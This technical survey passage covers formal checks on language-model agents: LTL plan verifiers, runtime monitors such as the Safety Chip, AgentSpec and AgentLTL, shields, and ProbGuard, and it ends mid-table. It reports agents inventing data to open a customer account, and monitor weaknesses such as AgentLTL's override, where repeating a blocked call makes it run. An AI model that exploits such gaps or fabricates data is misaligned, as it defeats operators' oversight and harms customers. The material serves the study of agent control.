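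Confirming a formula's English translation doesn't necessarily catch an error in the formula. VeriPlan's template for strict order is G(¬a U b), as in "nobody may brown the meatballs until somebody has mixed the ingredients". Applied to N1, this gives G(¬cancel U clear). The G makes the condition apply again at every step, so even at the step where the agent cancels, the formula requires another clear check first. It would reject every plan that checks once and then cancels. The template works only if b describes a lasting condition, such as "somebody has mixed the ingredients", rather than a single event. A translation back into English could easily hide this difference.

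VeriPlan also lets users set how strictly it applies each rule. The checker chooses which rules to test partly at random, and a rule with a lower setting is less likely to be chosen. Only rules at full strictness are certain to be checked. It makes sense to risk skipping a preference about meeting times, but not N1. In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort patients through a hospital because safety protocols forbid patients to walk alone. One participant set the escort rule to 70% because they wanted to "negotiate".

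The user study was small, with 12 participants. Each worked on two of three scenarios (the hospital, a dinner party and a weekly schedule) and used four versions of the system in each. They rated the full system significantly higher than the version with no model checker on perceived performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not on ease of use. Five participants gave up after at most two attempts when they couldn't correct the rules. The study didn't measure how many of the final plans complied with the rules, or how much the repairs changed the plans.

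### A planner for farm robots

In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) removed the user from plan verification. A farmer describes a robot's mission in ordinary language. From that description, one instance of Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan in XML, a structured text format, and a separate instance writes an LTL formula for what the mission should achieve. An ordinary program, not a language model, converts the XML for the model checker SPIN.

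The formula might still be wrong. Before SPIN checks the plan against it, another program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the farmer's request. If GPT-5 rejects them, the formula goes back for revision. If GPT-5 accepts them and SPIN then finds a violation, the system treats the plan as faulty and sends it back instead. All revisions, including syntax corrections, count towards a limit of 10 retries per mission.

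Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran 14 missions five times each. An attempt counted as successful if the models agreed, SPIN verified the plan and the result matched the user's intent. A conflict meant that GPT-5 rejected the formula or SPIN rejected the plan.

| Missions | Successful attempts | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with explicit wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 with vaguer wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
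| 4 from farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

90% of the attempts succeeded, and the system resolved 10 of 16 conflicts. All seven failures came from three missions. The table doesn't separate faulty formulas from faulty plans, so the number of plans that SPIN's feedback repaired is unknown. Mismatched brackets in the formulas caused many of the retries. Zuzuárregui and Carpin don't report running times.

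The formulas had to be in *co-safe* LTL, a fragment that can state that something happens eventually or in a certain order, but has no "always". It suits goals because a finite run is enough to show that the robot has reached one. But it can't express N1 or N2 as written here, or a rule that the robot must always stay inside the field.

One farmer proposed a mission in which the robot would plant a row 300 feet long in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The system had the field's dimensions, but its plan would have taken the robot out of the field, possibly into danger. The results list a mission with the same 300-foot row as succeeding in five out of five attempts. SPIN confirmed that the plan did what the farmer asked, but no formula required the robot to stay in the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such a system also needs constraints that apply to every mission.

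### How much repair depends on the feedback

VeriPlan tells its planner which rules it broke but doesn't return the path that broke them. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) suggests that the path is worth including. In this experiment, a language model answered questions about which actions a machine must take under a set of requirements, and a solver checked the answers. Only the feedback after a rejection varied:

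| Feedback | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| "Your answer is wrong" or similar | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

These results are for answers to questions, so the exact figures may not apply to plans, but the reason for the improvement probably does. For plan B, the message "you violated N2" is confusing because the plan contains a confirmation. The counterexample shows that the confirmation is missing when the refund fails.

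Feedback is of limited use if the planner can't handle the constraints. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) generated planning problems in five simulated settings and added between 1 and 10 temporal constraints, such as keeping a door locked throughout. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found a shortest valid plan in 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. GPT-5 and the other models also did worse with more constraints. Typical errors were taking actions whose preconditions didn't hold, ignoring constraints and losing track of where things were.

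If a planner wrote an acceptable plan in 10% of independent attempts, one attempt and eight retries would produce one 61% of the time. If it never wrote one, retries without useful feedback would not help. LexiCon's figures are probably too pessimistic for customer service, though, partly because its generator picks constraints that make the original solution longer, whereas N1 and N2 describe steps a good agent would take anyway. The models it tested also date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

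LexiCon generated and verified a problem about ten times faster than a language model solved one, so most of the delay in a repair loop of this kind would come from the planner.

### Whether the repaired plan still does the job

The easiest way to repair plan A is to delete the cancellation. Under the new plan, the agent looks up the booking and tells the customer that nothing can be done, which satisfies N1 and N2. To rule this out, the verifier must also verify that the plan meets the goal, for example with the formula G(clear → F cancel), which requires a clear check to be followed by a cancellation. A plan could still satisfy this formula by never running the check, so the operator would also have to require the check whenever a customer asks to cancel.

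The farm-robot planner has this protection because its formula specifies the mission, and a revised plan must satisfy the same formula. This ties the repair to the original goal, as long as the formula states that goal correctly. In VeriPlan, by contrast, users can respond to a failed attempt by relaxing a rule, so the plan may pass because the norm has changed.

*GAVEL* (2026), a planner for robots, relies less on the language model for repairs. It simulates the plan in a model of the world, and if an action fails, it derives the missing step from the action's preconditions. If the robot can't grasp an object because it is too far away, GAVEL inserts a step that moves the robot closer. If the object is in a closed container, GAVEL adds steps to go to the container and open it. The goal stays fixed throughout, and the language model has to write a new plan only when no such edit exists. The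 retry budget counts only the language model's attempts, so GAVEL can make several edits between attempts.

It is harder to say whether repair makes plans less efficient, because neither the VeriPlan study nor the farm-robot study compares plan lengths before and after repair. A longer plan isn't necessarily worse, since the norm itself may require extra steps. In one LexiCon problem, the shortest plan has 4 actions without constraints and 14 with them, because the robot has to detour around a locked door. A fair comparison would be between the repaired plan and the shortest compliant one. LexiCon computes the length of the shortest compliant plan in advance with a classical planner, but its language models get only one attempt at each problem, so it has no repaired plans to compare.

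### When a language model is the judge

Some systems described as plan verifiers don't use a program to test whether the plan satisfies a formula. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) translates a household task into LTL, and a program checks that the formula is well formed. The formula's propositions then go into a prompt, and a language model works through the plan, looking at each action alongside its neighbours and deciding whether to keep it, move it, remove it or add a missing step before it. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless describe this as LTL verification.

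The formula also made little difference to the results. Grigorev and colleagues compared the revised plans with reference plans. With Claude as the judge, the full system left an average of 9.5 ordering errors per plan. Without the LTL translation there were 9.8, and without the language model's review there were 16.5. Even after the full review, each plan lacked about ten actions from its reference plan. These comparisons measure similarity to a reference, so they don't show how many plans complied with a norm.

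The best window size was five actions. A window may be too short for N1 and N2, because the flown-status check may come long before the cancellation and the confirmation long after it. An automaton can relate these actions however far apart they are in the plan.

A language model can still be a useful critic. Dantas and colleagues cite one that found up to 90% of the errors in plans with no false alarms, and 96.5% of the action sequences settled within three rounds of revision. Such a critic needs no contracts or formulas, and it may notice mistakes that no norm mentions, such as a plan for making tea that never adds any tea. But the cited critic still missed at least one error in ten, and Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to review it.

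## Runtime enforcement of each action before it takes effect

A plan verifier must rely on assumptions about what the tools will return. A runtime monitor checks each call when the agent proposes it, so it can use the results of all earlier calls. It also works for agents that never write a plan.

### One call through the monitor

The monitor stores the trace and the current state of each norm's automaton. For every proposed call, it goes through six steps:

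1. Intercept the call before it runs.
2. Add the call to a copy of the trace.
3. Fetch any facts the norms need from the live system, such as the payment method in the booking record.
4. Test whether the extended trace would violate a norm, which for an automaton means entering a dead state.
5. Choose a response. If there is no violation, allow the call. Otherwise block it, replace it with a compliant call, insert another call before it, or ask a person.
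6. If a call runs, add it and its result to the real trace and update the automata.

The result in step 6 matters because the flown-status check satisfies N1 only if it returns "no flight flown". A cancellation that fails with an error also shouldn't create a duty to confirm it, so the monitor should wait for the result before moving to "confirmation owed". In step 4, however, the monitor has to treat the cancellation as if it will succeed, because it can't block the cancellation afterwards.

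Suppose the customer paid for RES123 by credit card and wants the refund sent to PayPal:

| Proposed step | What the monitor finds | Response | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up RES123 | No violation | Allow | Unchecked |
| Cancel RES123 | N1: no clear check yet | Block and explain | Unchecked |
| Flown-status check | No violation | Allow; the result is "no flight flown" | Checked |
| Cancel RES123 | No violation | Allow; the cancellation succeeds | Confirmation owed |
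| Refund to PayPal | N3: paid by credit card | Block and explain | Confirmation owed |
| End the session | N2: no confirmation yet | Keep the session open and remind the agent | Confirmation owed |
| Send confirmation | No violation | Allow | Checked |

Alternatively, when the agent first tries to cancel, the monitor could insert the flown-status check itself, since the check changes nothing and the reservation number is already in the proposed call. If the check passes, the cancellation can go ahead without another call to the model. The monitor could also replace PayPal with the credit card, but the customer hasn't agreed to that, so it is better to ask first.

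Some norms require comparing numbers, such as a rule that a refund must not exceed the fare. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that stores call counts and earlier argument values and compares them with limits at each step. Its LTLf automaton receives only the true-or-false results, so it stays finite even though the possible amounts are unbounded.

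### Security automata and edit automata

The theory of such monitors comes from computer security. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterized the policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's execution, and introduced *security automata*, which specify exactly this class. A security automaton reads each action before the program performs it and halts the program if the action would violate the policy.

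This method can enforce only safety norms. Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result as two conditions. First, the trace, or sequence of actions, must contain enough information to decide whether it complies. Second, nothing bad may happen in any prefix of a compliant trace, meaning the trace up to some point.

N1 meets both conditions, and so does N3 once the monitor has added the original payment method in step 3. N2 fails the second condition because a session that stops after cancelling violates N2, even though the same session would comply if it went on to confirm. Halting the agent right after the cancellation would make the violation permanent.

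*Edit automata*, introduced by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf, which lets them enforce some norms that are not safety norms. For N2, an edit automaton could hold back the cancellation until the agent proposes the confirmation, then carry out both. If the agent never proposed a confirmation, the reservation would remain. But this is awkward with tool calls, because the agent needs the result of the cancellation before it can truthfully confirm it. It is more practical to allow the cancellation and insert a standard confirmation if the agent tries to stop without sending one.

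Most monitors for language-model agents block the offending call and let the session continue, so they suppress actions without inserting any. Some events are outside any monitor's control. When a customer withdraws consent, for example, a monitor can only record the withdrawal and restrict what the agent does afterwards.

### Leaving compliant runs unchanged

A sound monitor could still interfere with agents that follow the rules. The theory therefore adds a second requirement, *transparency*, which is that the monitor must leave compliant runs unchanged. If the agent attempts the trace σ and E(σ) is the trace that results under the monitor, the two requirements are:

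- Soundness: E(σ) satisfies the norm for every σ.
- Transparency: if σ satisfies the norm, then E(σ) = σ.

Transparency is stricter than completeness, which only forbids blocking compliant behaviour. Suppose a monitor inserts a flown-status check before every cancellation, even if the agent has just run one. The monitor is complete because it blocks nothing that complies with N1, but it isn't transparent because it adds a call to runs that already complied. A transparent monitor inserts the check only when the cancellation would otherwise violate N1.

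Neither soundness nor transparency requires the monitor to help the agent after an attempted violation. A monitor that ends the session as soon as the agent tries to cancel without a check meets both requirements for N1, even if one more call would have let the agent finish the task.

### The Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip*, a 2024 conference paper by Yang, Raman and colleagues, describes an early monitor for language-model agents that tries to help the agent continue. It places an LTL automaton between GPT-4 and a household robot. GPT-4 translates English constraints into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. GPT-4 also serves as the robot's agent and proposes one action at a time. The monitor blocks any action that would lead to a state from which the automaton cannot accept.

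After the monitor blocks an action, the model is likely to propose it again unless its prompt changes. The Safety Chip therefore has GPT-4 explain the violation and adds the explanation to the agent's prompt. In one example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet. It must enter the living room before the bathroom, and the bedroom before the living room. The agent first proposes the bathroom and then the living room, and the monitor blocks both. After the second explanation, the agent plans a route through the bedroom that satisfies both rules.

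Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. One set of constraints covered the order of rooms, and the other also covered actions on objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

| Agent | Rooms: task done | Rooms: constraints kept | Objects: task done | Objects: constraints kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, not told the constraints | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
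| GPT-4, constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With the constraints in the prompt, the agent completed every task but did so safely only 56% of the time. The Safety Chip with checked formulas raised this rate to 98%. With unchecked formulas, success fell to 76% and 88%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to mistranslated constraints.

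They also tested the system on a real robot with up to ten constraints per task. It completed 98% of the runs and broke no constraints, while an agent with the constraints in its prompt obeyed them in only 34% of the runs. In three further tests, the constraints made the task impossible. The Safety Chip stopped the robot before it reached an unsafe state, but the agents without the chip attempted the task and broke the constraints.

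### AgentSpec

In Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, short rules take the place of the automaton. A rule for N1 could look like this:

```
rule @check_before_cancel
trigger cancel_reservation
check !has_clear_flown_check
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The *trigger* is an event, such as an action that is about to run, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The *check* is a list of conditions, written as program functions that can use the customer's request and the trace. If all of them are true, AgentSpec applies the *enforcement*, of which there are four general kinds:

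- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead.
- `invoke_action` runs a preset action.
- `llm_self_examine` informs the model of the violation and has it choose another action.

In the example, the temporal part of N1 is hidden inside `has_clear_flown_check`, a function the developer must write to search the trace for a clear check on the same reservation. This is flexible, but AgentSpec has no automaton that a program could analyze to find dead states or conflicts between norms.

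Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car. They gave the code agent 750 risky requests, such as uploading sensitive files, and report that AgentSpec caught over 90% of the unsafe programs. By their detailed counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's programs lacked the requested fault, which may explain the published figure. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 harmless ones run, which automatic blocking would have stopped.

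AgentSpec stopped the household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks, up to 79% of which it had carried out without AgentSpec, depending on the category. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with AgentSpec. One rule allows the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet. This prevents it from pouring water onto a laptop, but would also prevent it from watering a houseplant that the list omits.

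The car obeyed the law in all eight driving scenarios. The driving rules often adjust an action without blocking it. For example, when another vehicle is within ten metres, one rule sets new distances for following and overtaking. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the kinds of risk they then tested, so the results for the three agents apply to risks that a developer has anticipated.

Checking the conditions took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.1 milliseconds for the household robot, while complete runs took 25.4 and 9.8 seconds. The checking times don't include waiting for a user's answer or for the model to choose a new action, which can take far longer than the check.

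### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use a language with temporal operators and quantifiers over values in the trace, such as reservation numbers. N1 can take the form

∀ r ∈ cancelled: checked_first(r).

Here `cancelled` collects the reservation numbers from all cancellation calls. The condition `checked_first(r)` is true if every cancellation of r comes after a clear check on r. AgentLTL evaluates the condition separately for each reservation number.

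A developer would have to write `checked_first` as a custom function, because the built-in condition `Before` doesn't fit N1. `Before` compares only the first call to each tool, so after one check and one cancellation it would allow more cancellations without checks. It is also false if the agent never calls one of the tools, so a session about baggage would count as a violation.

Before each call, AgentLTL adds the call to the trace and tests whether it breaks a rule in a way that no later call could repair. N1 can fail this test, but N2 can't, so AgentLTL checks N2 only after the session. The experiments compare two responses to a violation:

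- *Block-and-warn* stops the call and warns the model. If the model immediately repeats exactly the same call, AgentLTL treats this as a deliberate override and runs it.
- *Soft-block* has no override, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The override makes block-and-warn unsound, because an agent could cancel without a check by asking twice. Models rarely did this in the experiments.

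Elkoussy and Perez ran each of seven models 360 times per setting. Each task was a procedure that required 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. The scores below are the average weighted share of rules satisfied, where 1 means the agent followed the whole procedure.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
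| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved five of the seven scores and slightly lowered the two that had been highest without enforcement. It raised the share of correct answers by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Soft-block lowered three scores, probably because a run that ends early can't satisfy rules about the calls it still had to make. On two types of procedure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave correct answers in about 37% of runs without enforcement, 40% with block-and-warn and 17% with soft-block.

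The two settings use the same rules. Since overrides were rare, most of the difference between them probably comes from whether the agent may keep trying after a block.

### A blocked agent has no plan

Even an agent that is allowed to keep trying can get stuck, because it chooses one call at a time without a fallback plan. Suppose the customer from the example has closed the credit card account. The monitor correctly allows the cancellation and blocks the refund to PayPal, leaving the customer with neither a flight nor a refund. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction can itself cause harm, and that the right response may be to undo earlier steps or involve a human. Soteria, described in a later section, addresses this by combining the monitor with a verified plan.

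### The verifier tax on τ-bench

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what an agent loses when its actions are blocked. They tested three agent designs, each with two small open models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B), on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They ran each combination of task, model and design three times, for 2,970 sessions in total.

The first design calls tools directly. The second adds a planner and a verifier, both run on the same model as the agent. The third also gives the verifier the rules of the airline or shop. When the verifier rejects a call, it returns a reason and the agent tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposed call runs anyway. Sah and colleagues then used a separate program to search the logs for three kinds of violation: acting before verifying the customer's identity, acting without the customer's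 consent, and using invented data such as a made-up customer number.

| Model and domain | Direct: success | Direct: safe success | Verifier with rules: success | Verifier with rules: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

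Dantas and colleagues report, as a central finding of their survey, that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and add that the finding rests on a single study that needs replication. But safe success was already at most 2.6% without a verifier, and was the same or slightly higher with one, so the experiment provides no evidence that blocking lowers safe success.

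The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in retail. In 93.7% of that model's retail sessions, the agent used invented data. The verifier can't have caught nearly all of these violations, so the 94% must refer to a narrower set of violations. It may have missed many because its instructions require it to approve every tool that searches for a customer. In one session without a verifier, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. A verifier that followed these instructions would have approved the search.

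Running the last proposal after three rejections hardly affected the results, though it looks like a serious design flaw. It happened in only 28 sessions, one of which succeeded.

Among sessions with no tool errors, the agent completed 18.7% of those with a rejection and 21.3% of those without, counting unsafe successes. Sah and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from a block, but these agents rarely finished a task even without one. The small difference between the two rates may be due to the block or to harder tasks.

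The increase in computation is clearer, with the verifier designs using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the direct agent. Some of the extra tokens go to the planner and some to the language model used as the verifier. A formal monitor doesn't use those verifier tokens, but it still has to wait while the agent tries again.

### Why blocking raised success elsewhere

Adding the Safety Chip to GPT-4 raised task success from 90% to 98% with the room constraints and from 94% to 98% with the object constraints. Both the Safety Chip and the verifier in the τ-bench study return an explanation when they block an action, so explanations alone can't account for the different results.

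One difference is how well the agents could do the tasks to begin with. GPT-4 completed at least 90% of the household tasks without help, partly because its prompt included an example showing the exact sequence of actions. The agents in the τ-bench study completed 5% to 29% of their tasks without a verifier. Telling an agent which rule it has broken is more useful if it can already do the rest of the task.

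Yang and colleagues also made sure that every simulated task was possible under its constraints, whereas in τ-bench the correct response is sometimes to refuse. In one τ-bench session with GPT-OSS-20B, a customer claimed to have booked a flight 10 hours earlier and wanted to cancel it for a full refund. The record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old, and the ticket was not refundable. The verifier blocked the refund, the customer insisted, and the agent transferred the case to a human, which the benchmark counted as a success. The block helped here because the agent gave up on the request, unlike in the household tasks, where the agent found another way to meet the request after being blocked.

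The quality of the check also matters. The Safety Chip reads the positions and states of objects from the simulator and tests them with an automaton. The τ-bench verifier is a small language model that judges from a prompt, and its instructions allow the most common violation. Agent-C's formal check increased safe success much more than this verifier did, for another small model on the same benchmark, although the two studies defined violations differently.

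The rules in AgentLTL's tests describe the procedure itself, so a warning, like a rejection by Agent-C, often reveals a missing step. An automaton can also help identify the missing step. When the agent tries to cancel without a check, the monitor can search for the shortest path from "unchecked" to a state that allows the cancellation. That path is a single flown-status check that comes back clear, so the monitor can tell the agent to run the check first.

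To catch invented data, Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that no earlier tool call has returned. This would also block the first lookup in most sessions, because the customer's name or number comes from the conversation, so the monitor would also have to accept identifiers from the customer's messages. It could then reject "John Doe" and prompt the agent to ask for the real name. If the customer refuses to give it, the agent has no compliant way to open the account and should decline the request.

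## Norms that span several steps and what each check can decide

How far a check can enforce a norm depends on when a violation becomes certain. A monitor can stop an agent from cancelling without checking first, because the violation is a single call that hasn't run yet. But when the agent leaves out a confirmation, the monitor has no call to block, since every call the agent made was allowed.

### When a violation becomes certain

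Norms over several steps fall into four classes:

- Prohibitions and preconditions, such as N3 and N1. A violation becomes certain at the forbidden call.
- Duties with a deadline, such as "confirm within three calls of cancelling". A violation becomes certain when the deadline passes.
- Duties due by the end of the session, such as N2. A violation becomes certain only when the session ends.
- Open-ended duties. Suppose an agent works through a queue of messages day and night and must eventually answer every report of lost luggage. However long a report has waited, the agent could still answer it, so no finite record proves a violation.

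The formal version of this idea is the *bad prefix*. A prefix is the trace up to some point, and it is bad for a norm if every possible continuation violates the norm. A norm is a safety norm if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. In the automaton, a bad prefix leads to the dead state.

A lookup followed directly by a cancellation is a bad prefix for N1, but a clear check followed by a cancellation is not a bad prefix for N2, because a confirmation may still follow. N2 is therefore not a safety norm, although a duty with a deadline is a safety norm.

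N2 becomes a safety norm if the trace also records the end of the session, because the rule is then "never end the session while a confirmation is outstanding". But a monitor can prevent a violation only if it controls the step at which the violation happens. It can block the agent's request to end the session, but it can't stop the customer from closing the chat or the server from crashing. The same limit applies to deadlines. If the agent must confirm within three calls, the monitor can block any third call that isn't the confirmation, but if the agent must confirm within ten minutes, the monitor can't keep the time from running out.

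### Satisfied, violated or undecided

Runtime verification, the field that studies monitors, uses three verdicts for an unfinished trace. The verdict is "satisfied" if every continuation complies, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" if some do and some don't. Here are the verdicts for a session in which the customer paid by credit card:

| Latest event | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
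| Flown-status check comes back clear | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| Agent cancels | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| Agent refunds to PayPal | Satisfied | Undecided | Violated |
| Session ends | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |

The verdict on N2 stays undecided until the session ends, whatever the agent does. Even a confirmation wouldn't settle it, because the agent could cancel again afterwards.

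A monitor needs a rule for traces whose verdict is still undecided. Kamath and colleagues considered accepting a trace only if every continuation satisfies the norms, but rejected this as too strict because a violating continuation may never happen. For N2, that test would fail before the agent made its first call. Agent-C therefore accepts undecided traces.

Some monitors split the "undecided" verdict in two, depending on whether the trace would comply if it ended now. This distinguishes "checked" from "confirmation owed", so the monitor can remind the agent when a confirmation is still due.

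### Why blocking calls cannot secure N2

Suppose the check has come back clear and the agent proposes the cancellation. The monitor allows it because a confirmation could follow. But the confirmation service is down, and every attempt to send the message fails. Blocking further calls won't get the message to the customer. The monitor could have prevented an unconfirmed cancellation only by blocking the cancellation itself, but at that point the agent had done nothing wrong.

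The agent can also stop before it completes a required step. The monitor can keep the session open and send a reminder, but the model may run out of tokens without acting on the reminder. A monitor that can insert calls, such as AgentSpec by Wang and colleagues, could send a standard confirmation itself unless the service is down.

Agent-C tests whether at least one continuation complies, which assumes that the tools will return the results that continuation needs. A stronger test is whether the agent can guarantee a compliant continuation whatever the tools return.

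### The cancellation as a game

A *shield* is a monitor that applies the stronger test. A program computes the shield in advance by treating the session as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses the results. The agent wins if the session complies with the norm.

Suppose the flown-status check has come back clear and cancelling always succeeds, but the confirmation service may fail. The agent can test the service first, and after a successful test the service is guaranteed to work for the next two calls. Leaving out lookups and other calls, the game has four positions:

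| Position | Move | Possible results | Does the shield allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing owed, service untested | Test | B if the service works, A if not | Yes |
| | Cancel | D | No |
| | End | Session complies | Yes |
| B: nothing owed, service works for two calls | Cancel | C | Yes |
| | End | Session complies | Yes |
| C: confirmation owed, service works for the next call | Confirm | A | Yes |
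| | End | Session violates N2 | No |
| D: confirmation owed, no guarantee | Confirm | A if the service works, D if not | Never arises |
| | Test | C if the service works, D if not | Never arises |
| | End | Session violates N2 | Never arises |

The program finds the positions from which the agent can win by working backwards from the compliant endings. If W₀ is the set of compliant endings, each round computes

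Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ {s : some move at s has all its possible results in Wᵢ}.

The first round adds A and B, because the agent can end the session there. The second round adds C, because confirming leads to A. D is never added, because the environment can return an error for every test and every confirmation. The program stops when a round adds nothing new. The shield then allows a move only if every possible result is in the set.

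Agent-C's test would allow the agent to cancel at A, because a confirmation might still succeed at D. The shield blocks the cancellation unless a test of the service has just succeeded. This in effect turns N2 into a precondition like N1, which a monitor can enforce by blocking calls.

At C, the shield also has to make sure the agent confirms. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) describes two ways for a shield to intervene. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which at C would contain only the confirmation tool. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose and corrects the choice only if it would lead to a violation, so at C it would replace any other call with the confirmation. If the model might write no call, the shield has to be able to send the confirmation itself.

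The result depends heavily on what the operator assumes about the environment. Without the guarantee, a successful test would give no information about the next call, so cancelling would always lead to D and the shield would block every cancellation. The shield would be sound but far from complete, because most of the cancellations it blocked would have gone well.

### What each check can do with each class

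A plan with branches is a strategy in this game, and its branches are the environment's possible results. A verifier that checks every branch is testing whether that strategy wins. This explains much of the difference between the three positions:

| Norm | Decoding a whole plan | Verifying a finished plan | Monitoring each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition or precondition (N1) | Masks the cancellation until the plan contains the check | Rejects the plan if any modelled branch skips the check | Blocks the call |
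| Duty with a deadline | Forces the confirmation into the plan in time, if the deadline counts steps | Rejects the plan if the confirmation is late on any modelled branch | Blocks other calls as the deadline approaches, but can't stop a clock |
| Duty due by the end of the session (N2) | Masks the end of the plan until it contains the confirmation | Rejects the plan if any modelled branch ends without a confirmation | Detects the missing confirmation at the end, unless it looks ahead |
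| Open-ended duty | Can cover only the reports known when the model writes the plan | Can search a repeating plan for a loop that never answers a report | Never reaches a verdict of "violated" |

The decoder guarantees that the finished plan contains a confirmation step, but not that the step will succeed when the agent runs it. A verifier can account for failure if the tool's contract covers it. But if the contract allows the service to fail forever, the verifier must reject every plan that includes a cancellation, just as the shield blocks every cancellation. The operator then has to assume more about the service or change the norm.

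A decoder that filters one call at a time during a session has the same limitation as the monitor. With no end of plan to mask, it can mask only the end of the session, and by then the cancellation has already gone through.

### Looking ahead with learned probabilities

A shield built for the worst case treats a service that fails once in a thousand calls like one that never works. A less strict shield could estimate how likely each action is to lead to a later violation and block only the risky ones.

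Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn such probabilities from an agent's past runs:

1. A developer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. A program counts how often each state follows each other state in the recorded runs and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The program can add 1 to the count of every transition the developer considers possible, so that rare events don't get probability zero.
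3. During a run, the monitor finds the probability P that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from the current one.
4. If P is below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. A higher θ makes it stricter.

Suppose an airline uses its logs to estimate how its agent behaves when the confirmation service is unreliable. At each step in the state "confirmation owed", the agent confirms successfully with probability 0.1, ends the session with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays in that state. The chance that it eventually confirms is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. When nothing is owed yet, the agent cancels with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the session, so P = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.4. With θ = 0.7, the monitor would intervene before the cancellation.

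With a reliable service, the probabilities in "confirmation owed" might be 0.6 for confirming and 0.1 for ending the session. P before the cancellation is then 0.87, so the monitor does not intervene. The monitor can distinguish the two situations only if the chosen facts include the state of the service.

For duties with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown that starts when the duty arises, goes down by one at each step, and resets if the agent fulfils the duty. If the countdown runs out, the system enters a violation state that it can never leave. The duty thus becomes "never reach the violation state", and the Markov chain gives the probability that this holds.

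They tested the countdown on traffic rules in a driving simulator. One rule gave the car ten seconds to stop after a yellow light appeared ahead. The driving software, Apollo, uses neural networks and hand-written logic rather than a language model. In all seven scenarios, the monitor gave a warning before the violation or collision, but the timing varied a great deal:

| θ | Warning time in the seven scenarios | False alarms on safe drives |
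|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The earliest warnings are useless in practice because they came at a threshold where the monitor also flagged every safe drive. At θ = 0.3, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. REDriver, an older system, warned sooner than this in three scenarios and later in two when run at its strictest setting. The researchers don't report REDriver's false alarms, so we can't tell from this comparison which system is better.

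The second test used a language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini, on household tasks. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning with the rule and the predicted risk to its prompt.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
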